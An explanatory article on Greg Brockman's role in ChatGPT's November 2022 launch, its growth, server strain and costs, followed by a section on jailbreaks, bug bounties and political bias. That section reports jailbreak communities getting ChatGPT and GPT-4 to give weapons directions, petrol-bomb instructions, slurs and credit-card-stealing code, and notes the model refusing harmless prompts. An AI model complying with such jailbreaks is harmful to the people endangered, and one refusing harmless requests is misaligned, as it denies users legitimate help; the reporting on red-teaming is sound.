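# Greg Brockman and the launch of ChatGPT, November 2022

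## What was released in November 2022, and what part did Brockman play?

OpenAI, an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco, released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. ChatGPT is a chatbot, a computer program that holds written conversations. Anyone could open an account and use it for free to draft an essay, find errors in code or ask a question. Its popularity surprised OpenAI's leaders, including Greg Brockman, the company's president and co-founder.

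Brockman grew up in North Dakota, moved from Harvard to MIT, and dropped out in 2010 to join the payments company Stripe, where he became chief technology officer. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* (September 2026), he said that when he decided to leave Stripe in 2015, its co-founder Patrick Collison sent him to the investor Sam Altman for advice, half hoping that Altman would talk him into staying. Instead, Altman and Brockman found that they both wanted to do something in AI. That July, Brockman attended a dinner that Altman hosted near Palo Alto, according to Kahn's *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Fortune, 2023). The guests, including Elon Musk, worried that Google might monopolise artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human intellect, because it had just bought the laboratory DeepMind. They founded OpenAI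 as a nonprofit rival. It added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, and Microsoft became its main backer.

Brockman was OpenAI's chief technology officer before he became president. In 2022 he also sat on the board of the nonprofit that controlled the company. He was chairman by November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed Brockman as chairman, as Fortune (2023) reported. Brockman had once doubted ChatGPT, but by August 2026 he oversaw it and all of OpenAI's other consumer and business products, according to The Verge's *OpenAI's executive exodus has one big winner*.

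### What OpenAI released

ChatGPT ran on a language model called GPT-3.5. A language model is a program that has learned from a vast body of text which words are likely to follow which, so it can continue any text a person gives it. That skill alone does not make it helpful. Kahn reported that OpenAI had found it tricky to get GPT-3, its 2020 model, to produce exactly what a user wanted. To address this, OpenAI used reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly.

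OpenAI (2022) described how it trained ChatGPT in the blog post that announced the chatbot. The company started from a GPT-3.5 model that had finished training in early 2022. Human trainers wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model. OpenAI mixed these with the training examples for InstructGPT, an earlier model tuned to follow instructions, and trained the new model to imitate them. Trainers then chatted with the resulting chatbot. OpenAI randomly selected some of the chatbot's messages, had the model generate several alternatives to each, and asked the trainers to rank them. It used the rankings to build a reward model, which scores an answer by how well people would be likely to rate it. OpenAI then used an algorithm called proximal policy optimization to adjust the chatbot towards high-scoring answers. It repeated this process several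 times.

The post illustrates the difference this made with a question about Christopher Columbus arriving in the United States in 2015. InstructGPT replied that he was very excited to be there. ChatGPT pointed out that Columbus died in 1506, then answered hypothetically.

Little of the technology was new. Software developers could already build GPT-3.5 models into their own programs. But at first the model had no graphical interface that an ordinary person could use, according to Business Insider's *OpenAI's president had no idea ChatGPT would be such a hit* (2023), a summary of New York Times reporting. OpenAI took the interface from a demonstration it had built for Bill Gates earlier in 2022. It also shortened the working title, "Chat with GPT-3.5", to "ChatGPT".

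In its launch post, OpenAI called the release a "research preview", a period of free use in which it would gather feedback and learn about the system's strengths and weaknesses. On the chat page, users could report bad answers and mistakes by the filter for unsafe content, and a contest offered up to $500 in credits for useful reports. OpenAI was most interested in harmful answers that might come up when nobody was trying to provoke them. Weise and Metz (2023) reported in a New York Times newsletter that people inside the company called the release a "low key research preview".

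The post also described ChatGPT as part of what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which the company releases successively stronger systems and uses what it learns from each to make the next one safer. OpenAI cited two earlier examples, GPT-3 and the code-writing model Codex, whose use by the public had shaped ChatGPT's safeguards. The company hoped to apply the lessons of ChatGPT to "the deployment of more capable systems". The post did not mention that OpenAI was already testing such a system, GPT-4.

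OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT sometimes wrote plausible nonsense, and gave three reasons why this was hard to fix. Reinforcement learning had no source of truth to check answers against. A more cautious model would decline questions it could answer correctly. The trainers' sample answers could also be misleading, because they drew on the trainers' own knowledge, while the best answer depends on what the model has learned. OpenAI also warned that the chatbot would sometimes follow harmful instructions or show bias.

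### How the company came to release it

The project had begun about a year earlier. The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024), which draws on interviews with four members of the team, traces it to WebGPT, a December 2021 tool that searched the internet and wrote answers. Team members liked its conversational format and tried something similar with GPT-3.5. In Kahn's account, the chat format was at first a way to train the model. A person in conversation keeps reacting to what the program writes, which steadily supplies the feedback that reinforcement learning needs, so a team started building a chatbot in early 2022. At the SXSW festival in March 2023, Brockman traced the story back to 2016, when the OpenAI researcher Alec Radford was working on chatbots while colleagues pursued what Brockman called "serious projects", according to IoT World Today's *The Story Behind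 ChatGPT* (2023).

The first people to try the chatbot were less enthusiastic than OpenAI had hoped. Brockman told Kahn that they weren't sure what they were supposed to talk to it about. The Verge's interviewees remembered that about 50 friends and relatives had tried the prototype and roughly one in ten used it every day. Two of those daily users, both company founders, used it for 12 to 16 hours a day. The team only later saw such heavy use as a sign of promise. Earlier that year, OpenAI had shown a chatbot at a Microsoft conference, where it attracted almost no attention.

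OpenAI then turned to expert chatbots for professionals in particular fields. These failed too, partly because the company lacked the right data to train them. Forbes reported in February 2023 that OpenAI shelved the general chatbot in autumn 2022 to work on such specialised alternatives, then returned to it in November after the alternatives failed to catch on inside the company (quoted in Willison, 2025). People interviewed by The Verge described a milder disagreement over whether to launch a narrower tool for meetings, writing or coding. John Schulman, another OpenAI co-founder, argued for keeping the chatbot general, and Brockman agreed in principle. Specialising in one field "just felt like we'd have to give up on the AGI dream", he said on a podcast that Fortune covered in May 2023.

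By November the company had a better, unreleased model, according to a February 2023 column by Kevin Roose of The New York Times, which Picciano (2023) reprinted in full in *ChatGPT Is Kicking Off an A.I. Arms Race!*. Staff had spent the year working towards GPT-4, which the company planned to release in early 2023 along with a few chatbots. In mid-November an executive, whom Roose does not name, told them to release a chatbot based on the older model in two weeks. The order confused some of them, and others would have preferred to wait for GPT-4, or at least for something more polished. Meta's recent failures were a warning, since its chatbot BlenderBot had flopped and it had withdrawn Galactica, a system for scientific writing, after three days.

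Accounts differ on who decided to launch ChatGPT, but neither of the two here attributes the decision to Brockman. The New York Times reported that Altman approved the launch about two weeks beforehand. Two members of the team, Liam Fedus and Christina Kim, told The Verge that Schulman had the deciding vote and chose the date, and that both he and Altman pushed for an early release. Both accounts could be true if Schulman won the argument within the team and Altman approved the launch for the company.

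The team cancelled its Thanksgiving plans. Kim recalled that most of the system already existed, so the team worked mostly on red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weak points. In an internal poll, most staff guessed that ChatGPT would draw between 10,000 and 50,000 users. Brockman hosted drinks for the team on the evening of 29 November. The next morning Altman announced ChatGPT on Twitter, calling it "an early demo" and "very much a research release". Many employees outside the project, including some who worked on safety, did not notice the launch, according to an Atlantic passage quoted by Willison (2023). ChatGPT had a million users within five days.

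### Brockman's explanations

Brockman has explained the release several times, and his emphasis has moved.

| Published | Where | What Brockman said |
|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | Fortune, by Kahn | OpenAI released ChatGPT almost as a "Hail Mary", after testers were puzzled and expert chatbots failed. He had doubted that it would work. |
| February 2023 | Forbes, as quoted by Willison | Nobody at OpenAI was "that enamored by it" or thought it really useful. |
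| December 2023 | The New York Times | On the eve of the launch he forecast "no more than one tweet thread with 5k likes". |
| September 2026 | Stratechery | OpenAI had to pay about 200 testers to use it. GPT-4, trained by about August, made GPT-3.5 look bad. The launch would put the serving infrastructure in place before GPT-4. |

There is strong evidence that Brockman expected little from the launch. He told Kahn so within two months of it, when claiming foresight would have been more flattering, and summed up his side of the argument as "I don't know if this is going to work." His colleagues' guesses in the poll were also low.

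The evidence for Brockman's famous forecast is a little weaker than it looks. It comes from a New York Times report published a year after the event, and in the passage that New Savanna (2023) reproduces, the reporters cite Brockman himself as the source for his low expectations ("he said"). Business Insider's summary of the report had him telling his staff this that evening. He may well have, since he was hosting them, but the Times passage does not specify an audience. The "Hail Mary" description, an American football term for a long, desperate pass, also changed in retelling. Kahn, paraphrasing Brockman, wrote that OpenAI released the chatbot "almost" as a Hail Mary. By February, Nolan was reporting in *OpenAI staff didn't think ChatGPT would be 'useful'* that Brockman had called the decision a last resort.

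The first three accounts, as given here, don't mention GPT-4, but it explains nearly everything in the fourth. Other reporting supports this part of the later story. Brockman told Stratechery that whenever OpenAI has a new model, its staff see only flaws in the one before and "can't imagine anyone would ever want to use it". Roose had reported much the same in February 2023: some employees, used to working with the most advanced systems, thought a chatbot on an older model might seem boring. He also wrote that GPT-4 had already gone through months of testing by mid-November, which fits a model that finished training in August. Access to GPT-4 would also explain the Forbes remark, since people who could use it were unlikely to be enamoured of GPT-3.5. OpenAI had yet to release GPT-4 in early 2023, which may be why Brockman said less about it then.

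The accounts of the testers are harder to reconcile. Brockman remembers about 200 whom OpenAI paid, while the team remembers about 50 friends and relatives whom Nick Turley, the head of product, emailed personally every day. Perhaps these were separate groups. The recollections do agree on what the tests showed. Brockman allowed that anyone close enough to the details could see "some signs of product-market fit", meaning evidence that people wanted the product. The two founders who chatted all day would be one such sign.

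Brockman's account of the purpose deserves more suspicion. In 2026 he said his thinking about the launch was "we just need to get the infrastructure out first". On this account, OpenAI would learn to serve a language model to the public with GPT-3.5 and have the infrastructure ready for GPT-4, which followed in March. The launch post doesn't mention this aim and is about feedback on the chatbot's answers. In 2024 Turley recalled wanting to release the chatbot and return after the holiday to see what people wanted from an AI assistant. Brockman's account also fits poorly with the description of the launch as a Hail Mary. If OpenAI mainly wanted practice running servers, a quiet launch would have been enough, and it would not have been a desperate move.

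Still, the idea that ChatGPT would prepare the way for GPT-4 dates back to at least early 2023, when Roose's sources told him that executives hoped to use the older model to collect feedback that would improve the new one. The emphasis on infrastructure appears only in 2026. Brockman, an engineer who had built payment systems at Stripe, presented this as his own thinking, so it may be a true memory of what he cared about. But the servers failed within hours of the launch and took up much of the following weeks, and a person who lived through that could easily come to remember infrastructure as the reason for the launch. The accounts from early 2023 are better evidence of why OpenAI as a company released ChatGPT.

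### Rivals and money

Journalists have reported motives that Brockman left out when he explained the launch to Stratechery. Competition is the better supported. According to Roose, some of OpenAI's top executives worried that other companies would upstage them by releasing chatbots before GPT-4 was out. He cited anonymous sources with knowledge of the company, and OpenAI declined to comment. Forbes also linked OpenAI's change of course in November to the excitement over Stable Diffusion, an image generator that a smaller company, Stability AI, had released in August. OpenAI may have wanted both to be first and to get feedback, and both were reasons to hurry.

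The other suggested motive is money. OpenAI was raising capital when it released ChatGPT, and in January 2023 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $10 billion more. The company needed the money. Documents that Kahn saw projected revenue of just under $30 million for 2022 and a net loss of about $545 million. Kahn wrote that "a cynic might suggest" the fundraising influenced the release date, but he cited no document or insider in support, and OpenAI told him the timing was coincidental. The recent failure of the expert chatbots and executives' fear of being overtaken could explain the date on their own, but they don't rule out the funding round as a factor.

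### What was Brockman's own doing

Brockman's documented part in the release is small. He was among the doubters, hosted the drinks, and made a forecast that turned out badly wrong. He was presumably one of the "top executives" who Roose says changed their minds, but Roose names none of them, and no published account describes Brockman ordering the launch or trying to stop it. Altman approved the release and announced it publicly. Schulman argued for a general chatbot and an early release date, and Turley, Fedus, Kim and their colleagues built and tested it.

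OpenAI credited Brockman with some contribution. The launch post ends with a list of 87 people to thank, which is not in alphabetical order and does not include their duties. Schulman is first, Brockman is 53rd, and Altman does not appear. The technical work that Brockman has since described in any detail was on the software that ran the model for users. OpenAI needed that work only after far more users had arrived than he expected.

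## What did Brockman post about ChatGPT's growth, and how was it kept running?

ChatGPT reached one million users on 5 December 2022. The highest guess in a staff betting pool had been 100,000 users for the first week, according to the Atlantic passage that Willison (2023) quotes.

Altman and Brockman both seem to have announced that ChatGPT had reached a million users. Most outlets quote Altman's post of 5 December, which appears in The Tech Outlook's *ChatGPT launched on Wednesday already crosses 1 million users!* (2022): "ChatGPT launched on wednesday. today it crossed 1 million users!" The Atlantic credits the news to a tweet by OpenAI's president, which was Brockman's title. Mollman (2022), in *ChatGPT gained 1 million users in under a week*, also credits Brockman, by name, with reporting more than a million sign-ups in five days. Neither article quotes his words. In March 2023, AI Impacts'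 *How popular is ChatGPT?* found no source for the claim other than Altman, who had an incentive to promote the product. But Mollman's article appeared on 9 December, four days after the milestone, so Brockman most likely posted about it too. A second post wouldn't make the number more certain, since both men would have taken it from the same company count.

Days later Brockman posted that ChatGPT had two million users. Altman asked him to delete the post and told him that advertising such rapid growth was unwise, according to two people who saw the exchange and spoke to Kevin Roose, whose column Picciano reprinted. Others told Roose that Altman feared a regulatory backlash and inflated expectations for later releases. Altman had celebrated the first million himself, so he seems to have changed his mind within days or thought one such announcement was enough. But in 2025 he announced that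 ChatGPT had gained a million users in an hour (Morris, 2025). In April 2026 Brockman posted that nearly a billion people a week were using ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, according to Telecomlive's *Nearly a billion people now use ChatGPT and Codex weekly*.

On 31 December, Brockman also posted a prediction that 2023 "will make 2022 look like a sleepy year for AI advancement & adoption". *Welcoming Our New Chatbot Overlords* (Bailey, 2023) quotes the line. Brockman already knew that GPT-4 was coming, which his readers did not. A month earlier, he had expected one popular tweet thread about ChatGPT.

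On 11 January 2023 Brockman wrote that OpenAI was "working on a professional version of ChatGPT" with "higher limits & faster performance", and linked to a waiting list. According to ForkLog (2023), the link led to a questionnaire about what price people would accept, in which OpenAI offered paying users access with no "blackout window". These windows, when the service shut users out, were common by then.

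### How many people used it

Published figures for ChatGPT's users in January 2023 range from five million to 100 million. The lowest is a Forbes estimate in *The A.I. Era Begins Right Now* (Konrad and Cai, 2023). The highest is from the investment bank UBS, reported by Reuters in *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (Hu, 2023). The American think tank ITIF (2023) also gave UBS's figure for December. Roose's number, from two people with knowledge of OpenAI's figures, falls in between.

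| Date | Users | Origin | Reported by | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 December 2022 | 1 million | Altman's post | The Tech Outlook | People who had signed up since the launch |
| Later in December | 2 million | Brockman's post | Picciano | Probably the same |
| End of December | 57 million | UBS estimate | ITIF | Users, with no definition |
| Mid-January 2023 | Over 5 million | Forbes estimate | Konrad and Cai | Users, with no method given |
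| January | 100 million | UBS estimate | Hu | People active during the month |
| Early February | Over 30 million | Two anonymous sources | Picciano | Users, probably since the launch |

Different definitions can explain at most part of this difference. ChatGPT required an account, so no more people could use it in a month than had ever signed up. If 100 million people used it in January, a total of about 30 million users by early February is far too low.

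The daily figures also conflict. Roose's sources counted about five million visits a day. UBS, relying partly on data from Similarweb, a firm that estimates website traffic, reported an average of 13 million different visitors a day in January, and there cannot be more visitors than visits. In the same week as the UBS report, Similarweb's *ChatGPT Tops 25 Million Daily Visits* put daily visits at five times Roose's figure.

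The 30 million figure is probably closer to the truth. Roose's sources were anonymous, but they knew the company's own numbers, while Similarweb was estimating from outside. Willison, in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, preferred Roose's figure for this reason, noting that Similarweb's estimates draw on data from some browser extensions. Traffic data may also count one person using a phone and a laptop as two, and include people who opened the page and found the service full. The UBS figure for December looks especially doubtful because Brockman had announced two million users that month, and reaching 57 million by New Year would have taken almost thirtyfold growth in a few weeks. The Forbes estimate was probably too low, or meant as a cautious minimum, because the total would have had to grow sixfold in about three weeks to match Roose's.

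Hu's article called ChatGPT the fastest-growing consumer application in history, and many others repeated this. The UBS analysts had been more careful, writing that "we cannot recall a faster ramp in a consumer internet app". AI Impacts found that the mobile game Pokémon GO had grown substantially faster, and that Instagram's Android version had passed a million users within a day. ChatGPT's growth was still remarkable, because Pokémon GO had months of publicity before its release, while AI Impacts found no news articles that mentioned ChatGPT before its launch.

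### Why the service kept failing

OpenAI had let people into its earlier systems gradually, so GPT-3 took about two years to reach a million users, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's ChatGPT breaks user records* (2022), and the image generator DALL-E 2 took about two and a half months. ChatGPT had no waiting list at launch, and Altman's announcement linked straight to the sign-up page, as Fortune noted, so people could sign up immediately.

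The service was failing by the next day. Journalists who tried it got an "internal server error", according to The Stack's *Could OpenAI's new ChatGPT displace Google?*, and Altman acknowledged "a lot more demand for ChatGPT than we expected". Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Is Too Popular for Its Own Good* describes how, within the first two weeks, a reporter logged out mid-conversation and could not get back in for a few hours. A notice cited "exceptionally high demand" and asked users to "hang tight". The following Monday, ChatGPT went down for about an hour, and users reported trouble for at least eight hours afterwards.

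OpenAI's paying customers had problems too. On 9 December, the interface that connects outside developers' programs to OpenAI's models failed for about 20 minutes, according to OpenAI's *Degredation across all API endpoints* (2022). The notice gives no cause, so ChatGPT may not have been responsible. Bailey wrote that by early 2023 ChatGPT's servers were regularly at capacity and people had to join a waiting list after all.

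Brockman told Stratechery in 2026 that "every single system you can imagine breaking, broke". One of the worst bottlenecks was the login system, an ordinary web engineering problem unrelated to AI. He recalled the team's bemusement at having built "this magic AI technology" and being stuck on whether people could log in.

Users who did get in needed time on a graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip that does many calculations at once. Evan Morikawa, who managed the engineers responsible for ChatGPT, explained this shortage in *Scaling ChatGPT*, which Gergely published. The program writes its replies in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To produce one token, it turns the conversation so far into numbers and multiplies them by the model's weights, the hundreds of billions of numbers learned in training. The result is a probability for each possible next token. The program picks one,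 adds it to the text and starts again, so a reply of 300 tokens takes 300 rounds.

Long conversations make this worse, because the model relates every token to every other. By Morikawa's rough count, predicting the 100th token takes about 10,000 operations and predicting the 1,000th takes about a million. Engineers avoid most of this work by saving the intermediate results for earlier tokens, so the GPU doesn't have to recalculate them. They keep these results in the GPU's own memory, which moves data about 100 times faster than the connection to the rest of the computer. But this memory is expensive and small, and the model's weights fill most of it.

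All the users on a GPU share its remaining memory. When it fills up, the system deletes the saved results of conversations that have been idle for too long. If a user sends another message in one of those conversations, the GPU has to process the entire conversation again. Morikawa wrote that memory ran short more often than processing power.

The GPU also has to move the weights from its memory into its processing circuits. It moves about the same amount whether it is serving one person or many, so handling many requests together is much more efficient. According to Morikawa, the H100, which Nvidia had recently introduced when he wrote, can do 591 calculations in the time it takes to move one byte, so with too few requests most of its capacity is wasted. With too many, the saved conversations no longer fit in memory. OpenAI took some time to learn to balance the two. Its first measure of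 load showed only whether a GPU was busy, which did not reveal either problem.

OpenAI could not rent more servers as traffic rose, the way an ordinary website can, because there were no more GPUs to buy or rent. It used GPUs wherever it could find them in Microsoft data centres around the world. Their distance from users mattered little, since generating a reply took much longer than sending it. Morikawa wrote that when ChatGPT displayed a message that it was at capacity, every GPU the company had for it was in use.

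### What OpenAI did about it

OpenAI took GPUs away from other work and got more replies out of each one. In the New York Times account that New Savanna quotes, engineers huddled over laptops near the office kitchen to pull computing power from other projects. Konrad and Cai reported that OpenAI quietly sent some of ChatGPT's traffic to its training supercomputer, which had thousands of GPUs, while long-term work on GPT-4 and other future models "took a back seat".

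This complicates Brockman's later explanation that the launch was meant to get the infrastructure ready for GPT-4. The launch did test the servers, but it also used computing power and attention that would otherwise have gone to GPT-4. It is unclear how much this delayed GPT-4, if at all, since the model still came out in March.

Brockman's own technical contribution was to help make each GPU more efficient. ChatGPT had launched with what he called "a fairly inefficient set of inference kernels". Inference means running a trained model to answer users, and kernels are small programs that carry out its calculations on a GPU. Faster kernels let the same chips serve more people, which was especially valuable when OpenAI couldn't get more chips. Nearly four years after the launch, he told Stratechery that he had written some more efficient code, then rephrased this to say that "we" had some on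 the research side. He did not say how much of it was his, and he said a group of colleagues moved the improvements into the public service.

He was also managing people by mid-January, when Konrad and Cai watched him lead a meeting of the ChatGPT team, whose members were all in their twenties and early thirties. He asked them to place themselves on a scale from "everything's on fire and everyone's burned out" to everyone being rested after the holidays. One answered, "I would say the holidays came at just the right time." ChatGPT had gone down for two hours the day before, and some people still couldn't get on during the meeting because of server problems. The meeting is good evidence that Brockman was closely involved in running ChatGPT six weeks after its launch.

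### What each chat cost

On 5 December Elon Musk asked Altman on Twitter what an average chat cost. Altman replied that the computing for a whole conversation probably cost "single-digit cents". At one to nine cents each, a million chats a day would cost $10,000 to $90,000 daily, or $300,000 to $2.7 million over 30 days.

Roose estimated that ChatGPT probably cost millions of dollars a week to run. If each of the five million daily visits that his sources counted had involved one chat, the cost would have been between $350,000 and $3.15 million a week. His estimate is therefore plausible only if the cost per chat was near the top of Altman's range or people had several chats per visit. Altman called the computing costs "eye-watering", according to The Decoder, and warned in December that OpenAI would have to charge eventually.

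The professional version that Brockman had advertised in January became ChatGPT Plus, which OpenAI announced at the start of February for $20 a month. OpenAI promised subscribers a faster and more stable service and said the revenue would help cover computing costs, as Hu reported. The plan was available only in the United States until 10 February, when OpenAI (2023) opened it to customers abroad. The fee would cover 2,000 conversations a month at one cent each, but only 222, or about seven a day, at nine cents. At the higher rate, a heavy user could easily have cost OpenAI more than the fee.

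## What misuse and jailbreaks followed, and how did Brockman respond?

By the end of March 2023, users had run into every fault OpenAI had warned of at the launch, from plausible nonsense to bias. In public, Brockman responded mainly to complaints that people could get around the chatbot's safeguards and that its answers leaned left politically.

### The problems of the first four months

ChatGPT sometimes failed even when users meant no harm. Bailey describes a user who asked which mammal lays the largest eggs. ChatGPT answered that elephants do and that some of their eggs weigh up to five pounds. A Semafor newsletter of 3 February 2023 found that the chatbot had given four different names for the record holder for crossing the English Channel on foot, which nobody has ever done.

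Teachers worried that students would have ChatGPT write their essays. In January 2023 New York City's schools blocked it on their networks and devices, but students could still use it at home. Bailey cites a report in Nature that fake biomedical abstracts written by ChatGPT fooled scientific reviewers about a third of the time. The International Conference on Machine Learning banned authors from using such tools to write papers.

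Offensive and politically slanted answers also got past the filters. Heaven (2023), in MIT Technology Review, lists songs about God's love for rapist priests among the worst outputs that OpenAI tried to stop. By early February, conservatives were calling the chatbot "woke", and Albergotti (2023), in Semafor, agreed that some of its answers were. The Washington Times (2023) reported that ChatGPT was more likely to comply with requests from the political left than from the right.

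The evidence of criminal use is weaker. Heaven mentions that ChatGPT produced malicious code for stealing credit card numbers, but doesn't say who asked for it or whether anyone used it. Bailey warned about automated propaganda only as a future risk.

Many of the worst outputs came from jailbreaks, prompts written to get answers that a model's makers have trained it to refuse. Early in 2023 Alex Albert, a 22-year-old computer science student at the University of Washington, set up a website where people shared jailbreaks and voted on how well they worked. He told Metz (2023), in *Sidestepping ChatGPT's guardrails 'like a video game' for jailbreak enthusiasts*, that a successful jailbreak felt like unlocking the next level. Some jailbreaks were harmless. Mark Riedl, a professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, used one to make ChatGPT predict the winner of a basketball tournament. But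 Albert had also obtained directions for building weapons, and other users got GPT-3.5 to produce slurs and hateful language, according to SC Media's *OpenAI to pay up to $20,000 for ChatGPT bug bounty program*. Jenna Burrell of the research group Data & Society told Metz that most of what she saw was "playful hacker behavior", though others could use the same methods less playfully.

### How OpenAI repaired the model

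Heaven interviewed four OpenAI employees for the article, which appeared on 3 March 2023. Two of them, Fedus and Schulman, had been closely involved in the launch. The others were Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy, and Jan Leike, who led the team responsible for making AI do what its users want.

OpenAI had not expected ChatGPT to need special precautions. Agarwal said the company did not see it as "a completely new risk" because GPT-3.5 was already available to developers. Staff and outside groups who tried to break the chatbot before the launch got unwanted answers, but GPT-3.5 gave those too. Schulman said that ChatGPT had been a bit more factual and safe than other models in OpenAI's "limited evaluations", and the company released it on that basis.

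Once the chatbot was public, OpenAI relied on repeatedly finding failures and retraining the model. It learned of failures from the reports on the chat page, from screenshots on Twitter and, according to Leike, from people who contacted the company quietly. In the first weeks, staff went through the worst examples and discussed how to fix each one. When they found a jailbreak, they added it to the training data for future versions, so that a later model could learn to resist it, and to the test data, so that they could check whether it had.

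OpenAI also looked for failures itself through adversarial training, in which one chatbot writes prompts meant to make another produce unwanted responses. The company adds the successful attacks to ChatGPT's training data. OpenAI had updated the chatbot several times by March.

OpenAI's post *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (16 February 2023) describes the part people played in retraining. OpenAI could not write a rule for every request, so it gave its reviewers guidelines covering a few broad categories. The reviewers rated sample answers, and OpenAI relied on the model to generalise from their ratings. Staff met the reviewers every week to settle questions about the guidelines.

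Generalising this way lets one correction cover many similar prompts, but makes the result hard to predict. The model may miss a harmful request because it is worded unusually, or refuse a harmless one that resembles something forbidden. OpenAI acknowledged both faults in the post.

The interviews suggest that OpenAI already knew about most of the kinds of failure that the public found. Leike said the company knew before the release that jailbreaking was possible, and Agarwal said that ChatGPT's popularity had made known issues critical. Schulman, however, admitted that he had underestimated how much people would "probe and care about the politics of ChatGPT", and thought that better choices of training data could have reduced the problem.

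### What improved and what kept returning

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it said the model was 40% more likely than GPT-3.5 to give factual answers and refused harmful requests more often (Fortune, 2023). GPT-4 still sometimes invented information. The repairs don't explain all of the improvement, because GPT-4 was a stronger model that had finished its main training before ChatGPT's launch. OpenAI could have used what it learned from ChatGPT's users only in the later adjustments.

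One jailbreak prompt on Albert's site that had worked on the original ChatGPT worked only occasionally on GPT-4, according to Metz. But a visitor soon sent Albert a different prompt, which he said could make GPT-4 explain how to build a petrol bomb. Riedl expected "sort of a race" in which old jailbreaks would fail as models changed and people would find new ones. Leike was optimistic that training could make jailbreaking much harder, but did not know whether the problem would ever go away entirely.

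Jailbreaking was still a problem in 2026. In July 2025 OpenAI (2025) offered $25,000 for a "universal jailbreak" of ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks for a user. To win, an invited tester had to find a single prompt that would get answers to ten questions about dangerous biology and chemistry. A year later OpenAI (2026) made a similar programme permanent and doubled the reward to $50,000 for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6.

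The higher reward is weak evidence about how well these models resist attack. OpenAI may have raised it because universal jailbreaks have become harder to find, so testers need more money to look for them, or because a model that knows more biology could do more harm. The 2026 announcement gives no success rate, and testers must sign a nondisclosure agreement. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises OpenAI for not revealing which safety reports it accepts or why. OpenAI evidently still thinks such prompts are worth searching for, but outsiders can't tell from these programmes how often an attack succeeds.

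### Brockman on jailbreaks

Brockman welcomed the jailbreakers. In March 2023 he shared one of Albert's posts on Twitter and wrote, "Democratized red teaming is one reason we deploy these models", meaning that the public was helping to do the work of professional testers. He added that he expected the stakes to rise a lot over time, and that OpenAI was "considering starting a bounty program" or a network of red teamers.

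The company was more guarded than Brockman. A spokesperson told Metz that OpenAI encouraged people to push the limits of its models and learned from what they did. But the spokesperson also said it might warn, suspend or ban users who kept entering prompts that broke its rules, so a hobbyist who took Brockman's post as an invitation could have lost their account.

A bounty programme followed within weeks, but it left out the kind of work Brockman had praised. On 11 April OpenAI (2023) offered between $200 and $20,000 for reports of security flaws. The rules excluded jailbreaks and other harmful answers unless they also caused a security problem that OpenAI could verify. OpenAI wrote on the programme's page that safety issues in a model "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", according to TechTarget's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program with Bugcrowd*. Users could still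 report these issues on a form, but without a reward.

This explanation has some merit. In March a bug had let some users see other people's conversations and may have exposed payment details. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline and patched the bug. Jailbreaks are harder to fix because the weakness lies in what the model has learned, and blocking one wording may leave many others that work. But this is a reason to judge jailbreak reports differently, and hardly a reason not to pay for them. OpenAI itself had run a contest at ChatGPT's launch that rewarded useful reports of harmful answers.

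OpenAI also forbade researchers from publishing the flaws they submitted to the bounty. Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, called this "shortsighted", because OpenAI might leave a dangerous flaw unfixed without the public knowing. Public screenshots, by contrast, had put pressure on the company from the first week.

OpenAI took up Brockman's other suggestion later, when it formed the OpenAI Red Teaming Network, a group of "trusted and experienced experts" it could call on to test its models. Unlike most hobbyists, experts can judge whether an answer about, say, a pathogen is really dangerous. But OpenAI picks the members, which makes the network much less democratic than what Brockman described.

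In March 2026, OpenAI opened a public bounty program for safety problems and again excluded most jailbreaks (OpenAI, 2026). It pays for some jailbreaks through private campaigns, such as the one on biology, and may reward other serious flaws case by case. OpenAI's 2023 and 2026 bounty announcements don't mention Brockman, and he may have had no say in the rules.

### Brockman on political bias

Brockman said much more about bias, but OpenAI had already set out its position in the February post. The company accepted that many complaints were valid. It said that it instructed reviewers in its guidelines not to favour any political group, and that biases which emerged anyway were "bugs, not features". It promised to improve ChatGPT's default behaviour, let users customise the chatbot within limits set by society, and ask the public what those limits should be.

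Elon Musk then confirmed that he planned to build an "anti-woke" rival. Brockman told The Information that the critics had a point. "We made a mistake," he said, because OpenAI had been too slow to let users customise ChatGPT. He added that there were some lines an AI should never cross. Business Insider's *At SXSW, OpenAI cofounder Greg Brockman tried to quell misinformation fears* (2023) reported that he returned to the subject at the festival in March. He told the audience that OpenAI had wanted the system to treat all mainstream sides equally, but "people were right to criticize us".

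His fullest answer is in Axios' *Checking in with Open AI*, an interview from the same festival. "I think we were too slow to respond to these criticisms," he said. He acknowledged that the system did not reflect OpenAI's goal of an AI that "isn't really on anyone's side". In the long run, he wanted society to set broad limits in a democratically legitimate way and let people have an AI that reflected their own values within those limits. He said he understood why people who did not see themselves reflected in ChatGPT got upset, and that everyone deserved to be part of the AI future.

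Brockman candidly conceded the criticism instead of blaming users for provoking the chatbot, but the two remedies he proposed, neutrality and customisation, are hard to reconcile. To make ChatGPT neutral, OpenAI has to decide which views count as mainstream and what treating them equally means. Customisation leaves much of that choice to users, who may want an AI that takes sides. The two can coexist if neutrality is only the default, as in OpenAI's post, but somebody must still set the limits on customisation. Brockman did not tell Axios how society would set them, and OpenAI was only beginning to test ways of consulting the public.

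OpenAI warned that customisation, taken to an extreme, could help malicious users and produce flattering AIs that "mindlessly amplify people's existing beliefs". Brockman did not mention these risks in the excerpts that Axios published. Customisation also would not correct the bias in the underlying model. Schulman came closer to identifying a cause with his remark about the choice of training data than Brockman did with his apology.

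NAB Amplify, a media industry site, accused Brockman of not taking a side and suggested that he might want to shift future criticism, or even lawsuits, from OpenAI to its users. It offered no evidence of this motive. It also wrote that he had called the safeguards against inflammatory answers a mistake, but The Information reported that the mistake he described was the delay in offering customisation.

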